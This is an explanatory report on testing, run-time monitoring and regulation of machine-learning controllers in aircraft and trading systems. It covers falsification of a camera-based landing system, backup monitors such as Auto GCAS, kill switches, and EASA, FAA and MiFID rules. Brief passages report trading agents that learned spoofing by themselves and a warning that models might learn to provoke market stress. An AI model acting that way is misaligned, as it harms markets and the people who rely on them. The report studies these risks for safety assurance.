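Even a correct evaluator cannot penalize something that the score leaves out. In falsification, engineers use an optimizer to search for conditions in which the controller breaks a stated requirement. They write each requirement as a formula that gives a safety margin, called robustness. If sideways speed must stay below 1.51 m/s and the aircraft reaches 1.2 m/s, the margin is 0.31. *Local Descent For Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) explains that the search reduces the margin to find cases where it is zero or negative.

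*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) tests a prototype that lands a small aircraft using a camera. A neural network finds the runway in the image, and other software estimates the aircraft's position from the runway's corners or markings. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft down a 3° slope. The tests used the X-Plane flight simulator, with a twin-engine Beechcraft Baron 58 approaching Ann Arbor airport in Michigan.

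They wrote five requirements for the final approach. In the table, V is the aircraft's stall speed and x is its distance from the start of the runway. All quantities are in meters and seconds.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Forward speed | 1.3V − 2.6 ≤ u ≤ 1.3V + 5.1 |
| Sideways speed | −1.51 ≤ v ≤ 1.51 |
| Rate of descent | 0 ≤ w ≤ 2u × tan 3° |
| Sideways position | −(x + 3,048) × tan 2° ≤ y ≤ (x + 3,048) × tan 2° |
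| Height | x × tan 2.3° ≤ h ≤ (x + 610) × tan 3.7° |

The descent formula, for example, forbids climbing and allows up to twice the normal rate of descent. All five conditions must hold until the aircraft is 5 m above the ground. The researchers wrote this requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen always, eventually or until something else happens.

These formulas can be incomplete too. The one for sideways position allows the aircraft to be 106 m to one side as it reaches the runway, although few runways are more than 60 m wide. Other limits may be too strict. When Shoouri and colleagues checked the formulas against data from two real flights, both broke the forward-speed requirement. The researchers suggested that the data might be noisy and acknowledged that their limits were rough estimates that pilots need not follow exactly.

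In the first search, the controller received exact data from the simulator, except that a program called Breach added noise to one measurement at a time. The researchers widened the range of noise until the aircraft broke a requirement. The controller tolerated errors of up to 6.5 m in sideways position and 2° in roll. The camera's average errors were much smaller, about 0.3 m and 0.07°, and a landing that used the camera and started on the correct path met every requirement.

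They then tested a grid of 441 starting positions, reaching 10 m above, below and to either side of the original. With exact data, the aircraft met the requirements if it began the final approach no more than 6 m off to one side or 7 m to the other. With the camera, those distances fell to 4 m and 6 m. Starting too far to the side tended to break the limit on sideways speed, and starting too high or low tended to break the limit on descent.

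Some of the landings failed because the aircraft swung so severely that the runway left the camera's view and the software could no longer estimate the aircraft's position. Testing the camera on recorded approaches would probably have missed this, because the controller cannot change where the camera points in a recording.

Breach had only five attempts at each noise level. If one noise pattern in ten caused a failure, five random attempts would miss them all 59% of the time. A directed search should do better, but five attempts are too few to establish that a noise level is safe. The tests also had no wind, and the neural network had learned from images made in the same simulator. Unlike the stress testing of ACAS X, the search did not favor likely failures, so it is little help in judging which failures matter most.

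Engineers still have to explain why their tests together justify using a controller. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building such arguments to reinforcement learning. It demonstrates the method on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding, which is much easier to argue for than an airliner would be.

### Taking over from the controller

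Run-time assurance protects against failures that testing has missed. A simple monitor watches the main controller and intervenes when a safety limit is near. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe several designs, the simplest of which repeats these steps many times during a flight:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor works out whether a backup controller could still keep the aircraft safe after that action.
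3. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup takes over.
4. The main controller regains control when the danger has passed, or only after a further condition, such as a pilot's approval.

The second step is necessary because an aircraft can be within every limit when it is already too late to prevent an accident. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car traveling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time.

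Suppose the landing aircraft from the worked example has a backup that brakes at 8 m/s². From 60 m/s, the backup needs 225 m to stop. If the monitor checks twice a second, the aircraft can travel 30 m between checks, so the backup should take over when 255 m remain. The aircraft would then stop on the runway even with the controller that never brakes. The monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without verifying the monitor again.

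However, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model used to derive it. For example, if a wet runway reduces the backup's braking to 5 m/s², the aircraft leaves the runway at 32 m/s.

The backup needs to be reliable, but it doesn't need to perform as well as the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to the approach. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777, for example, runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

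The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with a monitor of this kind, Auto GCAS, in 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g. If that path comes too close to the ground, it performs the maneuver. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller was a person, but the monitor would work the same way if a neural network were flying the aircraft.

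The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues say that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. A sudden pull-up during refueling or landing could itself cause an accident, so the system does not activate then. In tests to decide how late the system should act, pilots flew toward the ground at various angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that pilots would not consider a recovery a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

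Other designs change an unsafe action as little as possible instead of switching to a backup. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines an aircraft whose neural network proposes commands. If a command would take the aircraft out of its permitted area or too close to another aircraft, a filter replaces it with the closest safe command. A second monitor can hand control to a human safety pilot, who can also take over at any time.

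*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to check the backup's commands during operation instead of verifying the backup in advance. In simulated groups of F-16s, neural networks sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. This proof also depends on the model of how the aircraft move.

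A monitor can enforce only the limits that someone has written down. For example, a monitor that prevents collisions will not detect that a balloon serves its users badly or that a controller is wearing out the motors.

### Order limits and kill switches

Trading firms use similar protections. Before an order reaches the exchange, a program can reject it for being too large, too far from the current price or too expensive for the account. A kill switch cancels a trading program's waiting orders and stops it from sending more.

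A limit on the size of single orders cannot detect harm that comes from many orders together. Suppose no order may exceed $1 million, and a faulty program buys $10,000 of shares ten times a second. It spends $360 million in an hour, with no single order near the limit. In a similar case at Knight Capital in 2012, the SEC found that the firm made about 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares, or about 100 per trade, while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

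A limit on the total position would have stopped Knight much sooner, but other problems need different checks:

| Problem | Why each order looks acceptable | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway buying | every purchase is small | total position or spending |
| Selling into a falling market | each sale is a modest share of volume | a limit on price or on total sales per hour |
| Spoofing | traders place and cancel orders all the time | a recognizer for sequences of orders, such as Byrd's |
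| Moving a benchmark | the purchases are small compared with the contracts that depend on them | the trader's contracts in other markets |
| Collusion between programs | trading cautiously is legal | a comparison of several firms' trading |

A trader can also split a strategy's orders among several brokers, so detecting the strategy may require records that no single broker has.

Unlike an aircraft's backup controller, the kill switch stops the program without bringing the firm to safety. If the fund had used one when prices reached their low on May 6, 2010, it would have been left with 40,000 contracts unsold and much of the risk it was trying to avoid. If many market makers stop at once, the remaining traders may have nobody to trade with.

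A manual switch may also be too slow. Knight lost more than $10 million a minute on average, so a manager who took five minutes to decide would have cost the firm about $50 million. An automatic switch avoids this delay, but it may stop a sound program during a harmless burst of unusual trading.

### What aviation authorities require

Aviation authorities approve a design before it goes into service. According to Hobbs and colleagues, designers in commercial aviation must account for any dangerous failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot establish such a low rate, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure. Authorities therefore also examine how engineers developed the system.

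Existing software standards assume that engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement and test all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that neural networks do not fit these standards because engineers cannot trace individual numbers in the network to requirements. Every input also exercises the whole network to some degree, so one test case can achieve 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs.

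The general rules for approving aircraft are binding, but most of the documents written specifically for machine learning are not:

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | in force since August 2024 | binding law with duties that start in stages |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | guidance |
| FAA Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance | 2024 | strategy |
| EASA Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | November 2025 | proposed specifications |
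| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | draft guidance |

The AI Act affects aviation partly by changing the EU's main aviation law. EASA wrote the 2025 proposal in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first step in a longer rulemaking task.

EASA has started with low-risk uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment manufacturers, report that the agency would initially exclude machine learning from components in the two most critical safety categories. It would also accept only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only if the model is trained before use. The controllers in this account that learned by trial and error would not qualify.

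The June 2026 draft begins to address this gap. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning and covers operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. Consultation on the draft closed on August 12. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) proposes matching the amount of evidence to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. It also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The 2010 selling program supports that warning, since a person could have stopped it at any time.

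The FAA has focused more on individual projects. It worked with Collins Aerospace on a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. They chose this function because a wrong recommendation would pose little danger, and they agreed on what evidence Collins would need to provide. The project is a useful precedent for documenting a neural network, but a much weaker one for letting a network fly an aircraft.

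FAA (2024) slides distinguish "learned AI", which stays fixed after training, from "learning AI", which can keep changing in use. The agency will focus its first approvals on learned AI. According to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA warns that continued learning could weaken a system's original safety. It also holds the designer and developer responsible for meeting the requirements, "not the AI itself".

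*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

### What financial regulators require

Financial regulators generally let firms deploy trading programs without approving each one. In the EU, binding technical standards under MiFID II, the main law on investment services, have since January 2018 required firms to test a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially changing it, to keep the test environment separate from live trading, and to start with limits on what the algorithm can trade. Firms must also have a kill switch, limits on the price and size of orders, and alerts within five seconds of a relevant event, and they must review their systems every year.

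The US SEC's 2010 market access rule is also binding. It requires brokers that connect to an exchange, or let customers trade through their connection, to block orders that exceed set credit limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule covers shares and other securities but not futures, so it would not have applied to the E-Mini orders in the 2010 crash.

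These rules apply to both learning and handwritten algorithms, though regulators wrote them mostly with faulty software and excessive orders in mind. A program that spoofs could pass the required tests, because a test on past prices cannot show how its orders would affect other traders.

The UK kept most of the EU's standards after leaving the EU. The Bank of England's banking supervisor published its expectations for algorithmic trading in 2018. In April 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. The warning does not bind firms. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK markets, said in 2025 that it would rely on existing rules and did not plan new ones for AI. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, has published guidance on testing and monitoring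 algorithms, which binds firms only where national regulators adopt it.

### When nobody intended to manipulate

US law on market manipulation depends heavily on intent. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) notes that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing, which is placing an order with the intent to cancel it. A spoofer may leave the same records as an honest trader who cancels an order because the price has changed, and only the original intent separates them.

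This is a problem when a program learns to spoof by itself, as Byrd's agent did. The developer may have asked only for profit, and the program has no intention in the ordinary legal sense. Tsaknaki and colleagues also note that autonomous traders challenge rules designed around human intent and accountability.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also covers the effect of an order. An order can count as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. A regulator can therefore act without proving that anyone planned to mislead the market. The trader can argue in defense that they had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. Intent still matters in serious cases that lead to criminal charges.

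Some US fraud rules narrow this gap by covering recklessness as well as deliberate deception. A firm that kept running its program after repeated warnings would find it harder to claim innocence. Regulators can also penalize a firm for poor testing or supervision without proving manipulation. In 2013, Knight Capital paid $12 million to settle SEC charges under the market access rule, although nobody at Knight had intended the trades.

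Duties of this kind suit learning algorithms better than a search for intent does, because they apply to decisions people made, such as which objective, training market and tests to use, and whether to keep the program running. But a regulator still has to show what a careful firm would have done. If firms rarely test their programs against traders who respond to orders, a firm that skipped this test can argue that it followed normal practice. Clear rules on what to test would weaken that argument.

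The penalty may also fail to deter. If a program earns $20 million from spoofing and the regulator has a one-in-ten chance of detecting it, the fine would have to reach $200 million to remove the expected profit. A penalty for weak supervision might be much smaller.

### Approval before use and supervision during use

Aviation and finance regulators act at different stages partly because the systems they oversee change at different speeds. The physics of landing doesn't change, so a manufacturer can spend years testing one design and then install it in thousands of aircraft. A trading strategy may stop working once others notice it, so if it needed five years of approval, it would probably be useless by the time a firm could run it.

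Approval before use also depends on the system staying the same afterward. EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, requires manufacturers to reassess a model if they change the hardware or software it runs on. A trading program that keeps learning can change every day, so the program a firm runs in March may behave differently from the one it tested in January, even though no employee has edited the code. MiFID II requires new tests after a substantial change, but firms have to decide when many small updates amount to one.

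EASA also wants companies to monitor performance, unexpected behavior and changes in data after deployment, and EU trading rules also require tests before it. The larger difference is that an aircraft manufacturer must convince an outside authority that its system is acceptable before the system starts, while a trading firm usually makes that judgment itself.
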